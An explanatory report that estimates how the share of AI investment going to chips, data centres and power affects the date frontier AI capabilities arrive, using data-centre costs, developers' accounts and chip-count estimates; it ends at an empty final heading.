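# How the share of AI investment spent on infrastructure affects when frontier AI arrives

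## How investment becomes a trained model

Companies train AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Computing power, or compute, is therefore one of the main things that AI money buys. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's yearly AI capex is approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The rest of AI investment pays for applications (products built on top of models), researchers, data and other running costs.

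If investors moved a tenth of AI investment from data centres to applications, or the other way round, would AI reach a given capability on a different date? That date is when a frontier developer, one of the few companies whose models are among the most capable in the world, first has a model with that capability. This may be years before the model changes how people work.

Infrastructure spending can be expected to affect when frontier AI arrives because it buys the compute used to train models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and counts it among three drivers of progress, along with better algorithms and more data. It also warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and that capability would then depend more on algorithms. But only part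 of the world's AI compute goes to training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Even inside a developer, most compute goes to something other than training the model that customers eventually use. A cut in chip purchases could therefore reduce these other uses and leave training unchanged, or it could reduce training directly.

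### The chain

Three multiplications connect the money to the model.

New compute = total AI investment × infrastructure share × part spent on chips × computing power per dollar

Training compute = compute in use × one developer's part × part for R&D × part for the final run × run length × utilisation

Effective training compute = training compute × software efficiency

A bakery trade has all the same links, with ovens in place of chips.

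| Link | What it means | In the bakery trade | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment | All money committed to AI in a year | All money put into bakeries | Investors, lenders, company boards |
| Infrastructure share | The part that buys chips, data centres and power | Ovens and kitchens, as against recipes, staff and shopfronts | Nobody directly: it results from many separate budgets |
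| Part spent on chips | Chips and their servers, as against buildings, cooling and power | Ovens, as against walls and wiring | Cloud companies |
| Computing power per dollar | Speed of the chips that a dollar buys | Loaves an hour per dollar of oven | Chip makers, through design and price |
| Compute in use | All working chips, old and new | Every oven that is plugged in | Cloud companies, by how fast they install and retire chips |
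| One developer's part | The chips one company rents or owns | The ovens one baker has the use of | Developers and cloud companies, by contract |
| Part for R&D | Experiments and training, as against inference (running finished models for users) | Test bakes, as against bread for sale | Developers |
| Part for the final run | The run that produces the released model | The one cake that goes to the competition | Developers |
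| Run length and utilisation | How long the run lasts, and what fraction of top speed the chips reach | Hours of baking, and how full the trays are | Developers' engineers |
| Software efficiency | Capability gained per unit of training compute | A better recipe that needs less oven time | Researchers, as far as discoveries allow |

### From money to chips

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of deploying a modern server rack with 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including land, building, electrical systems and cooling. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives nearly the same split for whole data centres, with computing hardware making up $30 billion of a typical $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

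Analysts add up chips of different generations by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2024) with the same combined peak speed. Each chip in that rack equals about 2.5 H100s, according to the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The rack therefore supplies about 180 H100-equivalents, at around $25,000 each with everything included. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected the same price for 2025. But peak speed does not capture everything a chip is good for. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by peak speed but 4.6-fold by the ability to run AI agents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

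In a hypothetical but realistic case, total AI investment is $1 trillion and 80% of it goes to infrastructure. At $4.5 million a rack, that $800 billion buys about 32 million H100-equivalents. If the share were 70%, it would buy about 28 million, an eighth less.

The infrastructure share can also fall without any cut to infrastructure spending. If investors kept the $800 billion in infrastructure and put another $143 billion into applications, the share would drop to the same 70%, but the world would have just as many chips. A falling share can therefore delay frontier AI only if it comes with less money for chips than there would otherwise have been.

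No single organisation sets the share of AI investment spent on infrastructure. Carpinelli and colleagues describe an industry of three overlapping groups: hardware vendors, cloud companies that own data centres, and AI labs that train models. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, decide how many chips to buy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Money spent on applications can also end up funding compute, because an application company pays a developer to use its model and the developer spends part of that revenue on chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects such growth to let it secure a larger part of the world's compute supply.

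### From chips to a trained model

Outsiders can best fill in the rest of the chain for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million, or roughly a tenth. The R&D figures are from a year earlier, 2024, when OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute, including about $5 billion for R&D. Only around $500 million of the R&D spending paid for the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

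If those proportions still held for the larger 2025 fleet, final runs would get the equivalent of 125,000 H100s working all year. An H100 performs just under 10^15 calculations a second at the precision common in training. At 30% utilisation, that makes a little over 10^27 calculations, or FLOP, the unit for training compute. This estimate is rough because it mixes two years and combines several final runs, but it is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues put the largest single runs above 10^26 FLOP.

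Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the chip's peak speed, by utilisation and by 3,600 seconds to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and rents of $1.50 to $3.00. Under those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100-class chips could cost anywhere from about $120 million to $560 million. Because the cost of the same run can vary nearly fivefold, a developer's spending is an imprecise guide to how much calculation it did. Utilisation also differs between uses. Chips in research clusters sit idle more often, between experiments or after failed jobs, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of a developer's calculations than of its compute spending.

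The answer also depends on what counts as "training." Dean assigned 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and only 4% to research experiments, while the spending figures above leave about 7% for final runs of released models. The gap exists partly because Dean includes attempts to scale up to the next generation of models, and probably also because the sources disagree about how the chips were used. Dean calls these estimates a best guess.

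In either case, a developer could make its final training run several times larger without obtaining more chips, by taking compute from experiments or inference. It would then make fewer discoveries or serve fewer paying users. The discoveries matter because they contribute to the last step in turning investment into a trained model.

Software efficiency rises when better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute required, effective training compute doubles. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Bengio and colleagues use a range of two- to sixfold. Even a twofold gain exceeds the contribution of better chips, which increase the computing power a dollar buys by about 30% each year.

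Multiplying by software efficiency is a simplification, because efficiency gains can depend on how much compute is used. Epoch AI recounts an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These runs are tiny by current standards, so applying the pattern to frontier models is a long extrapolation. If it holds, some software gains appear only when developers also train with more compute, and a chip shortage would reduce both the amount of training compute and what each unit of it yields.

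### Yearly spending and the installed stock

Capex is an amount spent per year, but developers train models on the stock of chips that companies have bought over several years and still run. The computing power available for training therefore depends on earlier years' capex as well as this year's.

A change in spending therefore changes the total stock of chips by a smaller proportion at first. In the invented case above, the cut from 80% to 70% reduced one year's purchases by an eighth. Chip makers had already sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the total including that year's purchases would be 48 million instead of 52 million, only 8% lower. If the smaller share lasted, the gap would widen towards an eighth as newer chips made up most of the stock.

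The stock of AI chips keeps growing even when spending does not. According to Epoch AI, it roughly tripled in 2025, which means that buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing the total to 20 million. If buyers had frozen their spending at that level, and chips had improved by 30% a year for the same money, the stock would still have grown to about 37 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, ignoring chips that wear out. Growth would have slowed from threefold a year to 1.9-fold and then 1.6-fold. Chips also take time to start running after they are bought, so only about 16 million of the 20 million sold were probably running at the end of 2025.

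### One-time shifts and growth changes

Compute can change in two ways. A one-time shift is a single rise or fall in the amount of compute, after which growth resumes at its old rate. It moves every later milestone by about the same length of time. A growth change is a lasting rise or fall in the yearly growth rate, and it moves distant milestones much further than near ones.

Lowering the infrastructure share from 80% to 70% and keeping it there is a one-time cut of an eighth in the compute that a given investment buys. With compute tripling every year, buyers make up that eighth in about six weeks. A share that drifted for several years would change growth while the drift lasted, but it could not raise growth forever because it cannot exceed 100%.

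The same ceiling applies to the share of world compute that a developer uses. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the world's, and keeping up a fourfold yearly increase would require capex to more than double every year. Only total investment, computing power per dollar and software efficiency have no such built-in ceiling, so a lasting change in growth has to come through one of them. For example, disappointed investors might let total spending grow by 30% a year instead of the recent 70%.

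### Three meanings of "infrastructure"

Anyone who looks up the infrastructure share will find several incompatible numbers, because company accounts, venture-funding tables and national accounts use the word differently.

Companies use the word "infrastructure" differently. Alphabet, Google's parent, uses "technical infrastructure" for servers and data centres, as Carpinelli and colleagues report, which is close to the everyday sense. Amazon's accounts have an expense line called "Technology and infrastructure", and the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 list it among the lines in which the company recorded severance pay for staff. Treating that whole line as spending on data centres would therefore wrongly include the cost of employing engineers.

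Tables of venture funding classify money by the company that receives it, not by what it buys. Their "AI infrastructure" category often includes firms that sell databases, model hosting or programming tools and may own no data centres, and some tables include model developers in it. Adding venture funding to cloud companies' capital expenditure can also count some of the same money twice. For example, an investor gives a developer $10 billion, the developer spends much of it on rented compute, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy chips.

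National accounts classify investment by type of asset and have no category for AI. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that US statisticians record servers as computer equipment and software as intellectual property. When OpenAI trains a model on rented cloud servers, the cost can be recorded as investment in research and development. The servers and the model then both count as investment, which is correct because they are separate assets, but only the servers are infrastructure.

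For studying when frontier AI arrives, the infrastructure share is most usefully defined as the fraction of all AI investment spent on buying chips, data centres and power equipment, whoever the buyer is. The rent a developer pays for compute does not count, because the infrastructure was already counted when it was bought.

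## Company accounts: chips, buildings, applications and research

No company or statistical office publishes the infrastructure share, so anyone who wants it must piece it together from the accounts of companies that build data centres and developers that rent them, and from databases of private funding for applications.

### The price of a gigawatt

Builders measure AI data centres by the electrical power their computers can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. To compare the two, Epoch AI converts the up-front sum into a yearly cost by multiplying the price of servers and network equipment by 0.24 and the price of the building and its equipment by 0.13. With running costs added, the site costs about $8.5 billion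 a year, 60% of it for servers.

These figures determine how the $38 billion divides between computing hardware and everything else. If hardware costs S and the rest costs F, in billions of dollars, then S + F = 38 and 0.24S + 0.13F = 7.6 (the $8.5 billion less running costs). That gives about $24 billion for hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Servers cost about $21 billion of the hardware total, which leaves $3 billion for the network. An older Epoch AI estimate of $44 billion also had $14 billion for everything except hardware, so the two estimates differ only in the cost of hardware.

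Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put generators and turbines at about 6% of the total, transformers at 5%, uninterruptible power supplies (which carry the load through a power cut) at 4% and cooling at 4%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The table below applies those percentages to the $38 billion.

| Item | Approximate cost | Working life |
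|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $21 billion | 5–6 years |
| Network equipment | $3 billion | 5–6 years |
| Generators and turbines | $2.3 billion | 11–15 years |
| Transformers | $1.9 billion | 11–15 years |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | $1.5 billion | 11–15 years |
| Cooling | $1.5 billion | 11–15 years |
| Building, land, and other electrical and mechanical work | $7 billion | 11–15 years (land does not wear out) |

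The working lives are calculated from the two multipliers, each of which equals r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where n is the lifetime in years and r is the yearly return that investors require. For r between 7% and 10%, a multiplier of 0.24 implies a life of five to six years, and 0.13 implies 11 to 15. Epoch AI took the hardware lifetimes partly from the hyperscalers' depreciation disclosures, which state how fast they write off equipment. Lease terms are consistent with these lifetimes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic leases its chips for five years, while the lease on one of the buildings that will house them runs for ten, with options to extend it by another ten.

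Nobody knows yet how long current AI chips will stay worth running, and this greatly affects the yearly cost of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity matters much less. A gigawatt of computers running at 71% of capacity, with 14% extra for cooling and other overheads, uses about $590 million of power a year at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 7% of the total, so doubling the price of power would raise the yearly cost by only about that much.

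A building outlasts its chips, so the owner can refill it with new ones. A second set of servers and network equipment would cost $24 billion at today's prices, 37% less than the same gigawatt cost the first time. The saving could be smaller, since newer racks may need different cooling and power equipment. Still, companies that already have many buildings could cut construction sharply and keep adding newer chips for some years.

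Unlike some other estimates, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) doesn't give hardware the largest share. It assigns hardware only 35–40% of a $35–60 billion site, or $12–20 billion, and electrical infrastructure 40–45%. The hardware figure seems inconsistent with the paper's own one-gigawatt site, which has 8,000 racks. At the roughly $3 million per rack that Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply, the racks alone would cost $24 billion. The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's $44 billion was the cost per gigawatt of server power, and the same sites cost closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

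### What hyperscalers' accounts include

Hyperscalers own many of these sites, and their capital expenditure is the largest figure in any estimate of the infrastructure share. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Other totals for 2026 are lower; FactSet (2026), for example, expected the five largest spenders to exceed $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. The forecasts also depend on when analysts made them.

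IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about three-quarters of the five companies' spending goes to AI infrastructure and the rest to traditional cloud services. Not all of the AI spending becomes chips in the same year, because some of it pays for data centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some maintains existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

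Leases make the totals harder to compare. Epoch AI counts cash capex, meaning the payments for property and equipment that companies report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This omits new finance leases, which give a company long-term use of an asset that it pays for over many years. A hyperscaler that leases a data centre instead of buying one shows lower cash capex, although it gets the same computers. By this measure, the five companies' capex was growing by about 70% a year up to early 2026, and their cash from operations by 23%. Epoch AI therefore projected that capex would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

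They are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its life. A company that buys $24 billion of hardware and $14 billion of buildings pays $38 billion at the start. If it writes off the hardware evenly over five and a half years and the buildings over 13, its profits fall by about $5.5 billion a year. A spending boom therefore reduces cash immediately but takes years to work through to profits.

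The split between short-lived and long-lived assets also helps predict when spending will turn into compute. On Epoch AI's figures, a company that builds complete sites at a steady rate spends about 63% of its capex on short-lived hardware and 37% on long-lived assets such as land, buildings and power equipment. A company with a much higher long-lived share is probably preparing space for chips it will buy later, while one with a much lower share is filling space it already has. Two hyperscalers with equal capex can therefore add very different amounts of compute in a given year.

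National accounts offer an independent check on the AI investment boom, but they don't show clearly how the spending divides between infrastructure and other uses. Carpinelli and colleagues report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. They also report that software investment is roughly three times as large as hardware investment. Those two categories would put infrastructure at about a quarter of the total, but that share would be meaningless for AI because the software category covers every kind of business software. When they estimate how much the boom adds to US output, they subtract imports. This is correct for measuring output, but a count of chips should include imports because an imported server trains models as well as a domestic one.

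### What developers spend

Epoch AI has split the costs of the AI developers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research and development (R&D) compute, inference compute, staff and other items. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
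|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Counted with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

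All three companies spent more than half their money on compute. Inference takes a larger share where there are more paying customers. Anthropic's revenue covered 46% of its costs, compared with 9% for Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are the least certain because Epoch AI based them on press reports of the company's projections.

Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing can be used to check the press reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure costs of $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, a roughly fourfold increase. If costs grew steadily at that rate, the second half of 2025 would have cost twice as much as the first, for a 2025 total of about $7 billion. Epoch AI's two compute rows add up to $6.8 billion, so the press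 reports seem to have been close.

Compute's share of Anthropic's budget then held steady as the budget grew. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so compute was about 57% of the total. The other expenses included stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without those two items, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, which implies costs of about $14.4 billion. Compute was almost 70% of that, the same share as in 2025.

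Compute spending can rise faster than the amount of compute it buys. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill went on short-term contracts, which cost far more than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. About half of its compute spending therefore bought less than it would have with earlier planning. A developer that underestimates its needs gets less compute for its money, even if its budget is large.

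OpenAI's accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, use different categories. TechSpot gives the main ones:

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| R&D | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Cost of revenue (largely inference) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

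OpenAI's total costs, the sum of revenue and operating loss, were $12.5 billion in 2024 and $34 billion in 2025. R&D spending more than doubled, but its share of the total fell from 63% to 56%, while the share spent on sales and marketing rose from 9% to 17%.

OpenAI's R&D line includes researchers' pay and other costs as well as compute. In 2024 Denain and Wu's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute was about 64% of it. In 2025 OpenAI paid 55% of its R&D budget, or $10.59 billion, to Microsoft, and it may also have rented compute from other companies. A chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), based on Epoch AI's data, gives OpenAI $8.3 billion of R&D compute and $8 billion of inference in 2025, a total of $16.3 billion. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue also went to Microsoft. That would be about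 $6.1 billion, bringing OpenAI's payments to Microsoft to $16.7 billion. The two totals are close, but the sources differ on how much was for research.

Google and Meta are even harder to assess. Each publishes one set of accounts for the whole company, and Epoch AI cannot tell how they divide their chips among their own AI labs, cloud customers and other uses.

### Money for applications

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, 127.5% more than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute. The figure comes from a database by the firm Quid, which records private financing of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Stanford HAI also gives a wider figure of $581.7 billion, but $214 billion of that is mergers and acquisitions, in which the money goes to a company's previous owners and buys no new chips or software.

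The largest category by far is "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance", at $143.2 billion. It mixes companies that build infrastructure with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Stanford HAI advises against reading it as a precise measure of any one of those areas. Funding for applications is counted in the other categories. Medical and healthcare companies raised $11.8 billion, pharmaceutical companies $10.6 billion, cybersecurity $8.4 billion, AI agents $8.0 billion, autonomous vehicles $7.9 billion and robotics $7.8 billion. These six areas and twelve smaller ones, such as legal services, education and retail, total about $97 billion. Adding data management and internet-connected devices, which are partly applications and partly tools for building them, raises the total to about $143 billion.

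Hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $416 billion in 2025, more than four times the $97 billion in application funding. If only three-quarters of that capital expenditure ($312 billion) went to AI, infrastructure spending was still more than three times application funding.

Infrastructure's share of AI investment in 2025 was roughly 73% on these numbers. This divides the $312 billion by the total after adding $97 billion for applications and about $20 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on things other than compute. The share falls to 66% with the wider definition of applications and rises to 78% if all hyperscaler capex counts as AI. Because this range is so wide, nobody could reliably detect an actual fall from 78% to 66% from these accounts. At the threefold yearly growth in compute described earlier, such a fall would delay a given amount of compute by about eight weeks.

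The estimate also omits a lot of investment. Quid's data do not cover what established companies spend from their own budgets on AI products, such as Microsoft's work on Copilot, its AI assistant. They also omit Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. For infrastructure, hyperscaler capex excludes spending by smaller cloud companies and most Chinese ones.

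Funding totals and purchase commitments can also mislead about timing, since neither measures how many chips a company bought in a given year. Companies may hold money for years after raising it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, but these payments stretch over about two decades.

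Treating all private funding as money for applications produces a worse error. It makes infrastructure's share of investment appear to fall from 61% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, where the share is hyperscaler capex as a percentage of capex plus private AI funding. Most of this apparent fall comes from not counting model developers' money as infrastructure. They received much of the new private funding, and they spend more than half their money on compute.

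### One dollar, counted twice

In the deal to supply Anthropic with Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, the same money can be followed through several sets of accounts. According to Epoch AI, investors led by the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up solely for the deal. The company buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the lenders. Interest on the debt averages roughly 6%.

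1. The company spends $34.5 billion on racks. This is infrastructure investment, and it puts the chips in a data centre.
2. Anthropic pays rent. If the rent repays all the debt in equal yearly amounts at 6%, it comes to about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion over the lease.
3. An analyst who adds the purchase to Anthropic's costs gets $75.5 billion for racks that cost $34.5 billion. The difference is the rent, which repays the loan with $6.5 billion of interest and buys no additional chips.
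4. If Anthropic pays the rent with money from new shareholders, the same $41 billion can appear again in a table of AI funding.

The correct figure for infrastructure investment is $34.5 billion, counted in the years when the racks arrive. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips come in, and are due to pay out about $24 billion by summer 2027. The purchase doesn't appear in any hyperscaler's capex because the special company is the buyer. An analyst who looks only at hyperscalers to avoid double counting would miss these chips, as well as the programme's buildings, for which five other project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion.

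The servers usually belong to a cloud company, which may also own part of its customer. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, as Carpinelli and colleagues note, and OpenAI paid Microsoft about $16.7 billion in 2025, mostly for computing. Microsoft had already recorded the servers as capex when it bought them. The same server can therefore be counted as Microsoft's capex, OpenAI's operating cost and, through Microsoft's stake, an investment in an AI start-up.

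This overlap has a modest effect on the overall share for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23.5 billion on compute, around 6% of hyperscaler capex. Adding their rent to the $312 billion as new infrastructure would raise the estimated share from 73% to 74%, while counting all their costs as non-infrastructure spending would lower it to 69%. But the overlap is growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic spent almost $19 billion in the first nine months, so their combined compute spending will probably equal around a tenth of that year's hyperscaler capex.

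Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term chip rentals with Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. If Anthropic buys some of that equipment itself, spending that it now records as an operating cost will become capital expenditure. Its measured infrastructure spending would rise even if it used the same number of chips.

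## Chip counts: how much compute reaches frontier training

Two developers with the same compute bill can have very different numbers of chips, because rents depend on the type of chip, the length of the contract and the date of signing. Counting chips avoids this problem, but developers rarely publish a count. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore gives estimates for five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models). The estimates cover all the compute a developer can use for research, training and inference, whether it owns the chips or rents them, so chips that Google rents to outside customers don't count towards Google DeepMind.

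For December 2025, Epoch AI gives these figures in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a guess at the lab's part of it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
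| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's part of it |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Securities filings and data centre records |

Epoch AI estimates each row with a simulation that gives every uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws one value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. These 90% ranges are only as reliable as the inputs, some of which are educated guesses.

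### Turning gigawatts and rents into chips

OpenAI's chip count is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its total power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips using the consumption of standard servers. An H100, including its share of networking and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. Because OpenAI has a mix of old and new chips, Epoch AI assumes the mix follows Nvidia's sales in each year, with a delay of up to six months for installation, and estimates the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

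The largest risk in this method is misreading "capacity". Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment. If the figures also include cooling and other building loads, the true chip count is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

Rents provide a separate check. Epoch AI used OpenAI's cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 to estimate its rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that by the market price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 agree less well, at 506,000 from rents and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 based on power and 3.2-fold based on rents. This growth rate strongly affects how soon the leading developers could use up the world's supply.

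For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI is a competitor and has reasons to shade the number, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also has to guess how much of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt, but raising their share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15%. Known sites support a figure of around a million H100-equivalents. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000, a second site in Mississippi may have added 200,000, and Anthropic rented Nvidia and Google chips as well. Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025 but, according to the memo, had about 75% of OpenAI's power capacity. Either its capacity arrived late in the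 year or its chips were much cheaper, and probably both.

The estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest range because Google has never published how many of its chips the lab uses. Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Alphabet's accounts offer some support for this estimate. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for shared AI research and a few corporate costs, almost 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending, and Google's own chips cost less to run than rented ones. But the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute,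 which is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business.

The estimate for Meta works the same way. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly three-quarters of them running, and Epoch AI assigns about half of those to the frontier lab. Meta uses most of the rest to choose advertisements and posts for Facebook and Instagram. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which its parent company describes in securities filings. The main uncertainty is whether one batch of 110,000 chips was running by 31 December. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000, while its launch announcement gives 615,000.

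### Less than half of the world's compute

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide. If the five errors are independent, the total is likely between 5.2 and 7.5 million, or a third to just under half of the worldwide total. Josh You of Epoch AI had already concluded in May 2026, from rougher figures, that the five probably used less than half.

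The conclusion depends on how long chips take to start working after they are sold. If the lag is two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million chips would have been running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be slightly more than half of them. But a longer lag also means fewer working chips at Google and Meta. With the low end of Epoch AI's assumptions for those two companies, the developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. The count also excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. These could equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, which would add about three percentage points to the developers' share.

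The remaining compute serves smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology, robotics and other uses. Frontier labs could draw on it if infrastructure spending fell. Suppose a lower infrastructure share left the world with 8% fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, as in the earlier example of one year's cut. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have about 18% of the world's compute, could keep the same number of chips by raising their portion to about 20%. The cut would then slow the growth of video generators or advertising models, while frontier training continued as before.

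The buffer isn't free, though, because long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining compute and a developer that wants it must outbid the present user. Google, for instance, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that these are worth about 280,000 H100s, which puts the price at around $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025. Even allowing for the general rise in rents during 2026, Google is paying a large premium for speed. In May 2026, Anthropic took over Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for $1.25 billion a month. The deal required no new chips and added at least 280,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic's fleet, nearly a quarter of what it had in December.

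Suppliers can also refuse to provide computing power, a risk that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic but also compete with it, and they could put their own needs first.

### How long the buffer lasts

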